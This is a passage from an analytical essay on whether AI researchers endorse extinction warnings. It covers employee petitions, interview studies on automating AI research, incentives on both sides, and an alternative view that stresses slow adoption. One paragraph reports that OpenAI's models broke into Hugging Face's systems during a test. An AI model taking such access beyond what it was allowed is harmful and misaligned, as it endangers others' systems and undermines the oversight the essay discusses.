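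A petition doesn't record who read it and refused to sign, so even a very long list of signers can't show what share of a field agrees. The 1,171 signers of "Pacing the Frontier" are equal in number to 0.7 per cent of the arXiv authors whom O'Donovan and colleagues counted, and not all of them did research. The user akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list in late July, when it had 1,134 signers, including a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Anthropic employed 47 per cent of these signers and OpenAI 29 per cent, and nearly a quarter were anonymous.

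Open signature lists can also contain mistakes. Early versions of the 2023 pause letter listed LeCun, who had not signed it and disagreed with it. The wording is a more persistent problem, because organisers who want many signatures have to choose a sentence that people can accept for different reasons.

| Statement | What signers supported | Why someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might sign |
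|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Concern about misinformation or jobs |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Even a small chance deserves attention |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Develop tools for pacing automated AI research | More time to improve security and oversight |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Reject the company's claim to be safe | Dislike of its power or its lobbying |

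Even if every signer meant the same thing, their opinions would not add up as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the 1,171 employees had independent grounds for concern, and that each person's grounds were worth a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, which is almost nothing. Multiplied together, they would come to

1.01¹¹⁷¹ ≈ 115,000

That would be overwhelming evidence. If all the employees had instead seen the same test results and heard the same arguments, the combined ratio would be close to 1.01. The real ratio is somewhere between the two, but because the employees work for the same few companies, it is closer to 1.01 than their number suggests.

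The signatures disprove the generalisation that people building AI dismiss the danger, since the chief scientists of several leading companies have signed a request for ways to slow its development. They are less useful for measuring the field's opinion, which requires a survey that also records the answers of people who disagree. In the closest thing to such a survey from late 2026, more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping AI development, but the sample and question wording are unknown.

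### Twenty-five interviews about automating AI research

The companies' staff were mainly worried about AI that improves AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports what 25 researchers, out of 182 people invited, said about this in interviews a year earlier, in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

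Twenty of the 25 participants called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 transcripts, participants said it would amplify all the other risks, since faster progress would bring them about sooner. In 17, they feared that regulators and institutions would fall behind. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

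Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, whereas several academics expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Others expected shortages of computing power or data to limit the process.

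But the two groups partly agreed. Someone can doubt that progress will become explosive and still worry about what happens if it does. At least four of the nine academics must have considered the risk severe and urgent, because 20 of the 25 people did and only 16 worked outside universities.

The proportion, 20 out of 25, can't be generalized to the wider machine learning community because of how the participants were chosen. Field and colleagues found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops, mostly on related topics, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also looked for dissenters. To sort participants by their positions, they used Claude, a model made by one of the companies under discussion. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the totals.

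### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Company researchers can see models before the public does. One former employee told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and the confident objections that turned out to be false. Pachocki wrote that internal results had led him to expect progress fast enough for recursive self-improvement. If access explains why academics and company researchers disagree, academics should move towards the companies' view as models become public.

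The events of 2026 gave skeptics reason to revise their views of what AI can do. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That weakens the claim that language models cannot do original work, although proving a theorem is easier to check than choosing a good research direction. Company staff's access to unreleased models helps them less in judging whether future systems will seek power, since nobody has yet seen a superintelligent one.

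Selection is another explanation. Participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies, so those companies would contain more believers even if nobody changed their mind after arriving. The most alarmed employees may then resign, as Coxon did, which would reduce the share of believers. Former employees offer a partial test because they have seen the companies from inside but no longer work there. The four in the study had mixed views on how clear the path was, which suggests that inside access alone doesn't produce agreement, but four people are too few to be sure.

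Academics also face pressure from their peers. A doctoral student said that academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and one company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people may take a lack of criticism for a lack of knowledge. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of an intelligence explosion, so people in both settings had reasons other than the evidence to repeat their colleagues' views.

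Outsiders' first explanation for these warnings is money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and a warning that its product might end the world also implies that the product is powerful. Some readers therefore took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball likewise describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

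Financial interest explains exaggerated claims about capability better than it explains what Hubinger wrote. A company that sells itself as careful gains little when its head of alignment science says it has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, said he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post with some scepticism. Thomas was describing a hypothetical trade, but Coxon did give up his job. Dissenters can have financial interests too. LeCun now has his own company, AMI Labs, built on his view that the field needs something other than larger language models.

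The companies' conduct is a better reason for suspicion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) appeared in the same month as the employees' statement. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. This suggests that a warning can change what people in a company say, and perhaps what they believe, without changing much of what the company does. The employees who gave the warning may still have been sincere, since they seldom control the lobbying budget.

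### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's alternative

Some researchers reject the extinction warnings without thinking that AI is overrated. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving fast. They expect its effects to arrive more slowly, because people and organisations have to change before they can make use of it. They also take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

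They base part of their case on a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, and its performance on open-ended tasks with no clear test of success. If progress depends on automatic checking, a model could become superhuman at mathematics but remain mediocre at running a ministry. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

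This position fits the survey evidence better than either extreme, since researchers named misuse as their main worry far more often than extinction. However, no survey has asked researchers whether they agree with Kapoor and his co-authors, so the evidence does not show that theirs is the majority view.

Kapoor and his co-authors, like many of Field and colleagues' interviewees, think institutions adapt slowly. They expect this to limit how quickly AI can change the world, while the interviewees feared that AI would outpace the people meant to control it. Which view is right depends on whether someone has to adopt AI before it can have effects. A hospital has to decide to use a diagnostic system before the system can help or harm its patients. The AI company Hugging Face made no such decision before OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. That incident is evidence against relying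 on slow adoption for protection, but it also supports the case for resilience, since better security might have kept the models out.

### Whether the wider field still matters

If a few companies make the decisions, it might not matter what an ordinary ICML reviewer thinks about extinction. Pachocki gives some support to this view, writing that meaningful advances in algorithms tend to go along with access to computing power, which is why OpenAI sought far more of it than it had first planned. Secrecy could widen the gap between companies and outside researchers, who can't test models they can't use. Half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and only four expected public release.

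The September warnings also bypassed conference peer review. Hubinger posted his on social media and Pachocki published his on his company's website, and senators responded within days. Someone who wanted to change AI policy that month would have achieved more by persuading a few senior employees than by persuading many reviewers.

Companies still depend on the field for researchers, most of whom learned the subject at universities, where supervisors influence which dangers students think worth studying. Coxon appealed to this dependence when he urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions. The field may lose this influence if research becomes automated. One professor told Field and colleagues that companies would then need far fewer researchers, who would "become irrelevant".

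Review and outside checking are harder to replace. Pachocki wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards before companies could continue scaling. Those organisations would need staff who understand the models and don't work for the companies, and most people with that training belong to the wider field. If they regard loss of control as science fiction, they probably won't test for it very carefully. Conferences have begun to cover the subject, and ICML's 2026 programme included a workshop on AI with recursive self-improvement.

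Governments also continue to consult scientists outside the companies. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, about 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and the 220-page 2026 edition covers topics from deepfakes and job losses to biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a section on assessing the risk of losing control. Officials can ignore such advice, and Bessent cited China as his reason for refusing a pause, a concern that agreement among machine learning researchers would not remove. But when one company's chief scientist calls for a slowdown and another company's lobbyist opposes an audit, a minister has to ask someone else which of them is right about the technology.
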